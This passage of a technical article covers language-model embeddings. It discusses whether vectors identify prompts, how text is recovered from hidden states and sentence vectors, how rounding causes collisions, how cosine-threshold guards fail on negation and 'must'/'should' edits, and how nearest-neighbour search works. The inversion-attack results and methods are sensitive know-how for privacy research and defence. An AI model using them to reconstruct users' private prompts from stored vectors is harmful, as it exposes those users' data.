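The theorem applies to token sequences, and two different strings can become the same sequence before reaching the model. Some tokenizers convert text to lowercase, which merges "US" with "us". Some replace any symbol outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, so two rare symbols become identical. Truncation merges two long prompts that differ only after the cut-off. Developers can find all these cases by checking whether prompts with different text have the same token sequence.

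The theorem also doesn't directly cover the vectors that most search systems store. Encoders such as EmbeddingGemma 2 pool, project and normalise the token states, and developers may then shorten or round the result. Several of these steps are smooth, so a similar proof may be possible for some encoders. Such a proof would fail for averaged word2vec vectors because they ignore word order.

Finite precision causes collisions inside the model too. The proof treats parameters and states as exact real numbers, but many models compute with 16-bit numbers that keep only two or three significant digits. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that the last-token states of some pairs of different prompts get arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. One such pair is a sequence and the same sequence with its last token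 repeated, provided that the model's information about position fades with distance. Attention computes a weighted average, and repeating one token barely changes an average over many tokens.

An experiment with Gemma 7B compared a string of ones with the same string plus another one. At a length of about 50, the difference between their states was close to the smallest the number format could represent. Varying the digits delayed this convergence, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the states apart. These results are compatible with the theorem, because the states still differ in exact arithmetic. Ordinary prompts rarely contain such repetition, but logs, tables and long identifiers may.

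### Recovering the text from the vector

If every prompt has its own state, the state in principle identifies the prompt. Recovering the text is a separate problem, and SIPIT, the algorithm in Nikolaou and colleagues' paper, needs the hidden states at every position of the prompt to do it. It tries candidate tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first state, keeps that token, and repeats the process for each later position. The number of trials is at most the prompt's length in tokens times the vocabulary size. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds. The paper leaves efficient recovery from the last state alone as an open problem.

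Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also used the states at every position of GPT-2, with a different search method. They recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a longer and wider search. Most of the errors were common function words, which have many near neighbours among the model's token vectors.

Recovering text from a single vector usually relies on a trained model. The best-known method, vec2text, guesses the text, encodes the guess, compares the result with the target vector and revises. Its developers reported in 2023 that it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in their best setting. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied it to newer commercial encoders, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and up to five revisions. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 24.5% of general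 instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones, ignoring capitalization. For Mistral's encoder, the figures were 18.5% and 31.6%. The health prompts may have been easier because many follow set phrases such as "What are the symptoms of".

Inexact reconstructions were usually similar to the original, but the similarity score that Elaasar and Lopes used doesn't show whether they kept names, numbers or negations. A reconstruction that changed "lock" to "unlock" could still get a high score.

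Longer texts are much harder to recover. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to rebuild web text from a single last-token state of an ordinary language model. The table compares one of those models with the other results.

| Vectors available | Model and text | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| States at every position | GPT-2 Small, 20 tokens (Nikolaou and colleagues) | 100% of tokens |
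| States at every position | GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens (Słowikowski and Majewski) | 66.9% to 97.5% of prompts |
| One sentence vector | text-embedding-3-small, 60 to 80 characters (Elaasar and Lopes) | 24.5% of general instructions |
| One last-token state | Qwen 3 0.6B, 16 tokens (Badger) | 35.7% of tokens |
| One last-token state | Qwen 3 0.6B, 512 tokens (Badger) | 5.6% of tokens |

At 512 tokens, a decoder recovered 4.7% of the tokens even from the states of a small untrained transformer. The low scores don't contradict the theorem, because two states can differ in a way that no decoder learns to use within a practical amount of training. Badger trained each decoder for about 24 hours on one high-end GPU. The size of the vector isn't the main obstacle, since networks that Badger trained specifically to reproduce their input stored 256 tokens in one vector and recovered more than 95% of them.

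Attackers don't always need to train a large model for each encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reviews newer methods, including ALGEN, which needs only a few leaked vectors, and Zero2Text, which needs no leaked text or advance training but must query the encoder. An attacker who has a list of candidate prompts has an easier task still. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) added random noise to the states of Mistral-7B before storing them. With several simple kinds of noise, the nearest of 500 candidates was still the right prompt more than 90% of the time, even when the noise was strong enough to ruin the model's predictions. One kind of noise stopped a method that had recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts from clean states at every position. But none of the 1,536 noise settings Bell tested kept the states both moderately useful and moderately private.

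Averaging may not offer much protection by itself. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) found that an inversion method recovered almost nothing from pooled vectors with added noise, and credits pooling with much of the protection. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of pooling from that of the noise, and Elaasar and Lopes recovered 11.1% of general instructions from GTR-base, an encoder that averages its token states. Builders should therefore protect stored vectors as carefully as the prompts.

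### Measuring how distances stretch and shrink

Injectivity guarantees only that distances between vectors aren't zero. To measure how large they are, let F(s) be the vector for prompt s, and let d(s, s′) be the number of positions at which two token sequences of equal length differ. Von Strauss defines two measures over a set of prompts:

- The separation margin, m, is the smallest value of ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖ for any pair.
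- The co-Lipschitz constant, α, is the smallest value of ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖ / d(s, s′) for any pair.

The upper Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest value of the same ratio. For every pair in the set:

α × d(s, s′) ≤ ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖ ≤ L × d(s, s′)

If α is small, a large change to the text can barely move the vector, and if L is large, even a small change can move it far.

Two toy encoders show that an injective map can reverse the order of neighbours. Both treat whole words as tokens and map three home assistant commands to the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), with "lock the front door" at (1, 0). Encoder A maps "unlock the front door" to (0, 1) and "secure the main entrance" to (0.8, 0.6). Encoder B swaps those two vectors, so "unlock the front door" becomes the nearer neighbour of "lock the front door".

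| Pair of commands | Words that differ | Distance in encoder A | Distance in encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lock the front door", "unlock the front door" | 1 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| "lock the front door", "secure the main entrance" | 3 | 0.63 | 1.41 |
| "unlock the front door", "secure the main entrance" | 3 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Both encoders are injective and have a margin of 0.63. In the raw input space, the nearest neighbour of the lock command is the unlock command. Encoder B keeps that order of neighbours and encoder A reverses it, so injectivity and the margin don't distinguish the two encoders.

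The Lipschitz constants can guarantee that a prompt at text distance a stays closer than one at text distance b if L × a is smaller than α × b. Encoder B has α = 0.30 and L = 0.63, so the unlock command must stay closest, because 0.63 × 1 is smaller than 0.30 × 3. Encoder A has α = 0.21 and L = 1.41, which gives no such guarantee because 1.41 × 1 is larger than 0.21 × 3. But encoder A is the right one for the home assistant because it places the paraphrase nearest. Preserving distances between texts is useful only where those distances match differences between requests.

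Von Strauss estimated α and m in Llama and Qwen models, using the lowest 1% of values instead of the strict minimum, which a single odd pair can determine. As prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, the margin stayed fairly stable after correction for vector length, while α fell. Von Strauss interprets the fall as a sign that longer prompts are harder to separate. But part of it may occur because two randomly chosen texts differ at nearly every position, so α's denominator grows with prompt length even if the vectors stay equally far apart. Pairs that differ by one or two tokens would be a better test of small edits.

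In theory, small edits should matter less in long prompts. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on an earlier result that, if every token attends to the whole input, changing one of n tokens changes the states of the others by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This effect adds to the dilution from mean pooling. The bound doesn't carry over unchanged to decoder-only models, where early tokens have more influence.

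### Rounding and exact collisions

Developers often quantise stored vectors, which means rounding their numbers to save space. Suppose they round each number to the nearest multiple of a step δ. No number moves by more than δ/2, so a vector of d numbers moves by at most √d × δ/2. Two vectors can meet only if their combined movement covers the distance between them. Rounding therefore can't create a collision if:

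δ < m / √d

The smallest final-layer distance for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62, and its states have 4,096 numbers:

0.62 / √4096 = 0.62 / 64 ≈ 0.0097

This step is safe only for the sampled prompts, because a new prompt's vector could be closer than 0.62 to one of theirs. The sampled minimum is also uncertain. In a separate test of quantisation, Nikolaou and colleagues report 1.274 for the same model at full precision, which would allow a step of about 0.02. The bound is cautious, so a larger step may not cause any collisions.

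The same calculation works for sentence vectors. At a cosine of 0.96, the vectors for the lock and unlock commands are 0.28 apart. With 768 numbers per vector, any rounding step below about 0.010 keeps them distinct. If the numbers range from −0.2 to 0.2, 8-bit rounding has a step of 0.0016, which is small enough, but 4-bit rounding has a step of 0.027, which is too large to guarantee that they stay distinct. Vectors that remain distinct can still change places in a ranking, so a developer should compare search results before and after rounding.

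Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, and the smallest distances were 1.5 to 2.1 times as large as at full precision. Von Strauss, however, found 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the hidden states themselves were 4-bit, and none when they were 8-bit.

The experiments differ in whether they rounded the model's weights or its states. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different model, but that model still computes its states with finer numbers, so they can take a huge number of different values. Rounding the states forces them onto a coarse grid, where two nearby states can land on the same point. Von Strauss also used a single step size for each layer, set by the layer's largest number, so a few extreme values made the grid coarser for every prompt. A vector database that compresses its entries is rounding states, so the absence of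 collisions with 4-bit weights isn't evidence that 4-bit storage is safe.

### The selective gap

The margin and the Lipschitz constants don't depend on what a prompt means. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, defines a measure that does. For a given prompt, the developer writes one list of meaning-preserving edits and another of meaning-changing edits, encodes them all, and calculates the selective gap:

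selective gap = (smallest squared movement under a meaning-changing edit) − (largest squared movement under a meaning-preserving edit)

For vectors of length 1, the squared movement is 2 − 2 cos. In the illustrative figures for "lock the front door", the reversal has a cosine of 0.96 and the paraphrase has 0.85:

(2 − 2 × 0.96) − (2 − 2 × 0.85) = 0.08 − 0.30 = −0.22

The negative gap shows that the encoder fails near this prompt, where a harmless rewording moves the embedding further than a reversal does. No distance threshold can accept the rewording and reject the reversal. A positive gap would mean that some threshold handles every listed edit of that prompt correctly, though another prompt might need a different threshold.

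The result depends on which edits are on the lists. Adding the typing error, which has a cosine of 0.78, raises the largest harmless movement to 0.44 and lowers the gap to −0.36. Adding more edits can only lower the gap or leave it unchanged, so a positive gap on a short list is weak evidence.

The largest harmless movement can also help show which matches will survive a paraphrase. If a paraphrase moves a prompt's vector by a distance R, the vector's cosine with any stored vector changes by at most R, so a match that clears the threshold by more than R will still clear it after the paraphrase. In practice the bound is loose. When Koomullil used it to predict which paraphrases would change a prompt's ten nearest documents, the predictions scored only 0.13 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

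Koomullil measured the gap on 209 short questions, with 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits of each. The gap was positive for 30% of the questions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and for 20% with mpnet, an open encoder. Typical paraphrases restructured the whole question, while many meaning-changing edits replaced a word or two. The OpenAI model's share rose to 97% when the test counted only changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation as harmless and compared them with edits that swapped one named entity for another.

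The gap was positive for all 64 paragraphs (median length about 110 tokens) with the OpenAI model and for 63 with mpnet. This seems surprising, since a single changed word should matter less in a longer text, but the edits to paragraphs may have changed much more text than the edits to questions. The median gap for the OpenAI model was 0.39, so in half of the paragraphs even the mildest meaning-changing edit lowered the cosine to about 0.80 or less, a large drop for one word in 110 tokens. A developer who needs to detect a single "not" in a long prompt should measure the gap on edits that add only that word.

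## Testing whether nearby vectors mean the same request

A small edit to a prompt can change what the user is asking for while barely moving the prompt's vector. To test whether an encoder can detect such changes, a developer has to compare these edits with ones that leave the request unchanged and keep just as many of the original words. Without that match, the test can badly underrate or overrate the encoder.

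### Small edits that change the request

*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists three kinds of near-miss: attaching a modifier to a different noun, swapping roles, and changing what a sentence negates. Softened obligations and altered quantities also belong on the list, since Frias found that one working system handled them worst. The table gives an example of each for the home assistant, with whole words as tokens.

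| Change | Original | Edited version | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "open the blinds at noon" | "don't open the blinds at noon" | 0.83 |
| Obligation | "you must lock the door at night" | "you should lock the door at night" | 0.75 |
| Quantity | "heat the oven to 180 degrees" | "heat the oven to 280 degrees" | 0.71 |
| Roles | "text Mum when Dad gets home" | "text Dad when Mum gets home" | 1.00 |
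| Modifiers | "close the large window and the small door" | "close the small window and the large door" | 1.00 |

Swapping roles or modifiers leaves token overlap at 1.00, so no measure that ignores word order can detect the swap. The other edits also keep most of the words, while most faithful restatements do not. In ordinary text, the pairs with the most similar wording therefore often conflict in meaning.

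Encoders that match text with sound also have this problem. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) compared queries that exclude a sound with paraphrases and with versions that ask for the sound. In both model families it tested, the version asking for the sound was slightly closer to the original query than the paraphrase was. In one of them, WAVE-7B, adding or removing a negation changed the vector only 12% as much as naming a different sound did.

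Negation can also move a vector when the meaning stays the same. For example, "don't leave the door unlocked" asks for the same thing as "lock the door". *PSF-Med* (2026) reworded medical questions without changing their meaning and measured how far the vectors moved, using a clinical encoder. Rewordings that used negation moved them further on average than word substitutions did (0.274 against 0.237). So if a vector moves when someone adds "not", that is weak evidence that the encoder represents the reversed meaning.

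### Four variants of each prompt

A fair test separates wording from meaning by using four variants of each starting prompt, or anchor. Two variants make the same request and two make the opposite one. Within each of those pairs, one variant keeps most of the anchor's words and the other keeps few. For "lock the front door", the four could be:

| | Same request | Opposite request | Token overlap with the anchor |
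|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap | "lock the front entrance" | "unlock the front door" | 0.60 |
| Low overlap | "secure the main entrance" | "unbolt the main entrance" | 0.14 |

Both variants in each row share the same number of words with the anchor, so a score that only counted shared words would be the same for both.

AUROC measures how well the cosines separate the two requests. It is the probability that a randomly chosen same-request variant has a higher cosine with its anchor than a randomly chosen opposite variant. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every opposite variant scores higher. Suppose that three anchors give these made-up cosines:

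| | Same request | Opposite request |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap | 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| Low overlap | 0.80, 0.74, 0.70 | 0.76, 0.68, 0.66 |

The high-overlap row allows nine comparisons. The cosine of 0.95 is higher than all three opposites, while 0.93 and 0.90 are each higher than two:

AUROC = (3 + 2 + 2) / 9 ≈ 0.78

A tie would count as half. The low-overlap row also gives 0.78, so this encoder separates the requests fairly well once the wording is matched.

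Someone who wrote test examples without matching them for word overlap would probably compare restatements in new words with reversals that keep the original words. Every restatement in the low-overlap row scores below every reversal in the high-overlap row, so the AUROC would be 0/9, or 0. Comparing light rewordings with reversals in new words would give 9/9, or 1. Neither figure fairly measures how well the encoder separates meanings.

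### The matched-pair audit

Frias built a test of this kind for two tasks: deciding whether two statements express the same hypothesis, and deciding whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. Each task has ten anchors with four variants each, for 80 pairs in total. Frias matched the overlaps before running any encoder, so the encoders' scores couldn't influence the choice of examples. An earlier set, written by hand, had failed this check because the average overlap was 0.72 in one group and 0.52 in the other.

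The audit covered nine encoder configurations, which came from seven models. With two tasks, that gives 18 combinations:

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Unmatched: restatements in new words against reversals in the old words | 0.000 in 13 combinations, at most 0.040 in the rest |
| Matched: same against opposite decision, at equal overlap | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Control: high against low overlap, with the same decision | 0.975 to 1.000 |

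The encoders separated pairs almost perfectly by wording but much less well by decision. This contradicts the common belief that cosine similarity measures meaning. If it did, the matched scores would be close to 1.

The results on matched pairs contradict the other belief, that embeddings cannot represent negation and similar reversals. If they couldn't, every encoder would score about 0.5 on these pairs. On the high-overlap pairs, the two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, scored 0.900 and 0.895 for hypotheses and 0.790 and 0.820 for constraints. At equal overlap, reversals moved the vector further than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons, whereas in the unmatched comparison they moved it less in all 180 cases. An encoder that does not register reversals and one that registers them weakly could both produce an AUROC of 0.000 in the unmatched test, so that result cannot show whether embeddings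 represent reversals.

It is easy to draw false conclusions from unmatched comparisons. Frias briefly accepted two while studying this problem, and dropped them after a review.

The audit is small, with ten pairs in each cell for each task. The 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.900 runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 high-overlap comparisons were clearly better than chance. One language model generated the pairs, mostly short software and clinical instructions, and one annotator labelled them, so the ranking of the encoders might change with other texts. The gap between the unmatched and matched results is too large to be explained by sampling error, though its size would vary with how people write.

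### Thresholds in working software

An encoder can rank pairs well and still have no usable threshold. Balanced accuracy averages the share of same-request pairs that a gate accepts and the share of changed pairs that it rejects, so a gate that accepts everything scores 0.5.

In the made-up example, a threshold of 0.90 works best for the high-overlap row. It accepts all three same-request variants and rejects two of the three opposites, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83. The low-overlap row needs a threshold of 0.70 to reach the same accuracy. A single threshold for both rows can reach only 0.67, because 0.90 rejects all the low-overlap same-request variants and 0.70 accepts all the high-overlap opposites.

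For the real encoders, the best threshold differed between the high- and low-overlap pairs by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. Frias then tried five fixed thresholds, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95 and taken from working software and vendor advice, on all 18 combinations. Across the 90 results, balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.700, and the median was 0.525.

Frias also tested the production guard for rewritten instructions, which uses a cosine cutoff of 0.60. The guard accepted all 56 changes that broke the meaning, with cosines from 0.832 to 0.9997. It also accepted all 15 harmless rewrites, so on these examples it had the same effect as no guard. Even a threshold tuned on the test examples would not have raised balanced accuracy above 0.58.

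The AUROC for each kind of change shows where the guard's encoder did worst. Frias wrote one set of examples within the project. The other set came from a separate authoring session that had no access to those texts or the code.

| Change | Project's own examples | Separately written examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
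| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The 0.000 means that every harmless rewrite moved the vector further than every softened obligation did. The examples aren't matched for overlap in wording, which partly explains the low values. But a guard in use also receives unmatched texts, and changing "must" to "should" in a safety instruction can matter as much as adding "not".

Other components had similar problems at their default settings. LlamaIndex's answer checker accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. In 20% to 90% of cases, LangChain's redundancy filter discarded a document that disagreed with another one. Frias read the test suites of four components and found no test pair with similar wording but opposite decisions, so those tests couldn't have exposed the fault.

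### Edits of equal size, long sentences and hidden states

Another way to control for wording is to make the edits that change a sentence's meaning as small as the edits that preserve it. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, inserted one word at a random place in each sentence, either "not" or an article such as "the". They plotted the cosines for each kind of edit as a curve and measured how much the two Concept Separation Curves overlapped, from 0 for fully separate to 1 for identical.

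The encoders differed greatly, as they did in Frias's audit. On short Dutch descriptions of job skills, the curves' overlap was 0.02 for the Dutch encoder GroNLP, 0.20 for the multilingual LaBSE and 0.98 for MPNet. The edits were harder to distinguish in longer sentences. On English web text, LaBSE's overlap was 0.36 for short sentences and 0.56 for sentences of all lengths.

Some of these figures need caution because inserting "not" at a random place often produces ungrammatical text and may not reverse the sentence's meaning. The overlap also doesn't show which edit moves the vector further. On the Dutch descriptions, FastText, an older encoder, had an overlap of 0.67, but its vectors moved less for "not" than for an article. MPNet's cosines had a second peak near −1, which is so unusual after a one-word insertion that it may come from how the test ran the model.

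The 44-word funding sentence from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* is a less controlled example. Its embedding moved less when the sentence was negated than when the harmless phrase "very well" was added. But the negation added only one word and the harmless edit added two, so some of the difference may come from the size of the edit.

Hidden states inside generative models also reflect both wording and meaning. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) measured how strongly the hidden states of different tokens vary together in multiple-choice prompts, which is different from measuring the distance between two prompts' vectors. Edits that changed the meaning altered this pattern more than superficial edits did. But rewrites that kept the meaning also altered it strongly, sometimes more than edits that changed the meaning.

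Eliasof made a tighter comparison by keeping the number of tokens equal, using 30 sets of prompts for Pythia-2.8B and 20 for Qwen2.5-7B. Changing "left of" to "right of" in a sentence about Alice and Bob altered the late-layer pattern more than renaming both people did. As in Frias's audit, an effect of meaning became clearer once the edits were matched. However, the measure depends on which answer is correct, and the reversal changes that answer, so part of the effect comes from the measure itself.

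### Swapped words and PAWS

Word order needs its own test. PAWS, a 2019 dataset from Google researchers, contains pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, only some of which are paraphrases. The two messages about texting Mum and Dad would fit well among the non-paraphrases. *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) used English pairs from PAWS-X, the multilingual version of PAWS, and matched the word overlap of paraphrases and non-paraphrases. On 900 pairs, typical encoders separated the two groups with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best of 19 reached 0.70.

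These scores are well below the 0.79 to 0.90 that Frias measured for the strongest encoders on high-overlap reversals. One likely reason is that a reversal usually introduces a word with a different meaning, while a PAWS pair may contain the same words in a different order. Frias's sample was also much smaller, so chance could explain some of the difference. An encoder that separates "lock" from "unlock" may therefore still fail to separate "text Mum when Dad gets home" from "text Dad when Mum gets home".

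The vectors do contain some information about the difference that cosine similarity misses but a classifier can use, as was true of BERT's early sentence vectors. Deng took sentence vectors from generative language models and gave classifiers the two separate vectors for each pair. After training on 49,000 pairs, a linear classifier scored between 0.52 and 0.58, but a small neural network reached 0.72 to 0.75.

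### Running the test on a real system

The following procedure adapts Frias's design for a developer who wants to test a threshold gate:

1. Choose anchors from real prompts. Include long and short ones, and cover every kind of change that would be costly to miss.
2. Write four variants of each anchor without looking at any encoder's scores. Ask a second person to label them independently.
3. Calculate the token overlaps and revise the variants until the same-request and changed versions match within each row. Check each anchor separately, because equal averages can hide large differences.
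4. Encode everything with the production settings, including the label, the vector length and the numerical precision.
5. Calculate the AUROC separately for high and low overlap, and again for each kind of change. As a control, check that the encoder separates high from low overlap.
6. Choose the threshold using half of the anchors and measure its balanced accuracy on the rest. Keep all four variants of an anchor in the same half.
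7. Freeze the threshold and test it on texts by another author, with the mix of wording that users actually produce.

Ten anchors are enough to reveal a large failure but too few to choose between two good encoders. The width of the uncertainty interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of anchors, so 40 anchors would make it about half as wide. The selective gap from the previous section can then identify individual prompts where the encoder fails.

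Results may differ between the two overlap levels. If the AUROC is near 0.5 at both, cosine similarity isn't detecting the change and no threshold will help. If the AUROC is high at both but the best thresholds are far apart, cosine similarity is useful for ranking variants with similar wording, but a single threshold for both levels will still make many mistakes.

Balanced accuracy also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A home assistant that rejects a harmless paraphrase only has to process the request again, but one that accepts a reversal may unlock the door. The developer of such an assistant should first limit the share of reversals it accepts, then measure how many paraphrases still pass.

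### Quick repairs

Frias used the guard's two sets of examples to test three repairs that a developer might try first. The first two rows of the table show balanced accuracy, and the last row shows AUROC.

| Repair | Project's own examples | Separately written examples |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the mxbai encoder | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Add token overlap as a feature | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use an entailment model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

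Switching to the mxbai encoder failed, even though it was one of the best on the matched pairs. The guard's examples had natural wording, so reversals again kept more of the original words than restatements did, and a single cosine threshold couldn't correct for that.

A formula combining cosine and token overlap worked on the project's own examples but was close to chance on the separately written ones. Frias had fitted it on the 80 matched pairs and predicted before the test that it would pass. Harmless rewrites had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 with their originals in the first set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second, so a given overlap didn't mean the same thing in both sets. The sets contain only five and ten harmless rewrites, so even the 0.750 was weak evidence.

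An entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. The confidence interval for its score on the separate examples runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so it is unclear whether the model helps at all.

Changing the distance formula is no better. One pipeline that Frias examined projected its unit-length vectors into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that can suit models trained in it. Frias proved that, for such vectors, the new distance grows whenever the ordinary distance does, so the nearest neighbours stay in the same order.

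### Retraining the encoder

Retraining can make an encoder more sensitive to particular changes, but usually makes it perform worse elsewhere. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences. They trained MPNet to place the negated versions farther from the originals and the hedged versions closer to them.

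In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) trained a small encoder to place a faithful rewrite closer to the original than a near-copy with one wrong fact, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium". Deng trained three encoders directly on PAWS pairs. The table shows the main gains and losses. For Deng's experiment, it gives the results for BGE-base.

| Training | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negation and hedging (Truong and colleagues) | Correct rankings on NevIR, a negation test: 8.1% to 40.6% | MTEB retrieval score: 43.1 to 35.8 |
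| Facts (Adeola) | Faithful rewrite ranked first: 0.4% to 29.4% | Accuracy in classifying entailment from the vectors: 71% to 53% |
| PAWS (Deng) | AUROC on PAWS: up to 0.930 | AUROC on duplicate questions: 0.829 to 0.693 |

NevIR gives a model two documents and two queries that differ in negation, and the model must rank the documents correctly for both queries. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, so MPNet went from well below chance to moderately above it. But the training could make softened obligations harder to detect. Truong and colleagues treat a hedged sentence as a match for the original, and their list of hedges includes "should". A developer who needs to distinguish "must" from "should" would have to include edits that replace one with the other as negatives.

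Adeola's starting score of 0.4% makes the original encoder look worse than it probably is, because the test compares near-copies that keep almost every word with faithful rewrites that are on average five times as long as the originals. The original encoder did worse as the rewrites got longer. After retraining, the average cosine was higher for the rewrites than for the near-copies (0.982 against 0.950), but the near-copy still ranked first in about 71% of cases.

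The retrained encoder also gave low similarity scores to texts that left out details. Its training rewrites were meant to preserve every fact, so omissions counted as differences. This helps when two texts must contain the same information, but a good summary has to leave some out. The correlation between cosine similarity and human ratings of summary relevance fell from 0.41 to 0.12.

### Judging the two prompts together

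If separate vectors can't show whether two prompts make the same request, a system can use them to find candidates and let another model compare each candidate with the query. Deng tested this kind of comparison by giving both sentences to a generative model in one prompt and training a simple classifier on the last token's hidden state. Across Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with at least 1.5 billion parameters, the classifier's AUROC on PAWS was between 0.90 and 0.96. The AUROC fell to about 0.5 when Deng replaced the second sentence with an unrelated one, so the classifier was using the relation between the sentences.

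Reading both texts together isn't enough. Among cross-encoders, BGE-reranker-large scored 0.940 on the same kind of test, but two models trained on the MS MARCO search dataset scored only 0.545 and 0.558. Their training rewards finding a relevant passage, and a sentence with swapped roles is still relevant.

Deng also tried the combination in a simulated question-answering system with 2,222 stored sentences. For queries whose correct match had a word-swapped twin in the store, cosine similarity ranked the correct sentence first 47% of the time. Combining it with the classifier raised this to 90%. When the store contained only the misleading twin, the combined system still answered 55% of queries, compared with 99% for cosine alone.

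The classifier also needs suitable training examples. When used alone on real duplicate questions from Quora, the classifier trained on PAWS chose the right match only 43% of the time, compared with 86% for cosine similarity. Training it on 500 pairs of Quora questions raised its score to 80%.

For simple exclusions, a system can instead apply the logic outside the vectors. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six image-text encoders with queries such as "no umbrella". An image that contained the excluded object outscored one without it in 81% to 91% of comparisons, even though five of the encoders had extra training on negation or word combinations. CLIP's text vectors contained a consistent signal for "not", but it was too weak to change the ranking. Scoring each image for the object and reversing the score put the images in the right order 88.7% of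 the time. This method requires a program to identify what the user wants to exclude, and Alshehri and colleagues tested it only on queries with one or two objects.

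## Finding similar queries and deciding when to reuse an answer

A system that reuses saved answers must find the stored prompts whose vectors are nearest to a new prompt's vector, then decide whether one of them is the same request. Standard algorithms make the search fast and fairly accurate. The decision is harder, because the nearest vector may belong to a prompt that needs a different answer.

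### Exact search

The simplest search compares the new vector with every stored one. For vectors of length 1, each comparison is a dot product, so searching a million vectors of 768 numbers takes 768 million multiplications. This always finds the nearest vector, but the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of stored prompts.

Exact search may be fast enough for a small store. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) ran 20,000 prompts through an exact search in 56 seconds, or about 3 milliseconds each. But they estimated that repeating the search for every setting they wanted to test, on about 210,000 requests, would take 19 hours. An approximate index reduced this to a few minutes.

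### Approximate search with HNSW

Hierarchical Navigable Small World (HNSW) is a widely used approximate index. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) describes it as a layered graph that links nearby vectors. The bottom layer contains every vector, and each higher layer contains a smaller random selection. With a typical setting, one vector in 16 also appears in the second layer and one in 256 in the third. Links in the upper layers cover long distances because the vectors there are sparse.

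A toy index with ten stored points on a line shows how the search works. Each point has links to the nearest point on either side in the same layer:

- Top layer: 9, 60
- Middle layer: 9, 31, 60, 88
- Bottom layer: 2, 9, 17, 25, 31, 36, 48, 60, 74, 88

A search for the point nearest to 37 starts at 60 in the top layer:

1. In the top layer, 60 is 23 away from the query and its only neighbour, 9, is 28 away. No neighbour is closer, so the search drops down a layer.
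2. In the middle layer, 60 has links to 31 and 88. The search moves to 31, which is only 6 away, finds nothing closer and drops down again.
3. In the bottom layer, 31 has links to 25 and 36. The search moves to 36, which is 1 away. Neither of its neighbours is closer, so it returns 36.

The search calculated seven distances instead of ten. The reduction is much larger in a big store because the number of steps grows roughly with the logarithm of the store's size.

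With more dimensions, this walk can stop at a vector that is closer to the query than all its neighbours but isn't the closest overall. HNSW reduces this risk by keeping a list of the closest vectors found so far in the bottom layer. A setting called ef limits the list's size. The search repeatedly explores the neighbours of the closest unexplored candidate, and stops when the list is full and that candidate is further from the query than everything on it. A larger ef finds more of the query's true nearest neighbours but takes longer.

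To add a vector, HNSW uses the same search to find candidate neighbours. It considers them from nearest to farthest and links to one only if it is closer to the new vector than to any neighbour already chosen. This rule spreads the links in different directions, which helps because linking only to the closest candidates could leave a tight cluster cut off from the rest of the graph.

Recall measures the quality of the index as the share of the true k nearest vectors that the search returns, so finding nine of the true ten gives a recall of 0.9. To measure it, a developer runs an exact search on a sample of real prompts and compares its results with those from the index. If the system uses only one neighbour, the developer should measure recall with k set to 1, because a recall of 0.9 over ten neighbours doesn't show how often the nearest one is missing.

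### Index errors and representation errors

A search can return the wrong query because of an index error, where it misses the nearest vector, or a representation error, where it finds the nearest vector but that vector belongs to the wrong query.

Suppose the home assistant has stored "unlock the front door" and "secure the main entrance", and a user asks it to lock the front door. In the earlier illustrative figures, the unlock command is closer to the request. A perfect index would therefore return the wrong command with a recall of 1, while an index that missed that vector would return the correct paraphrase with a recall of 0.

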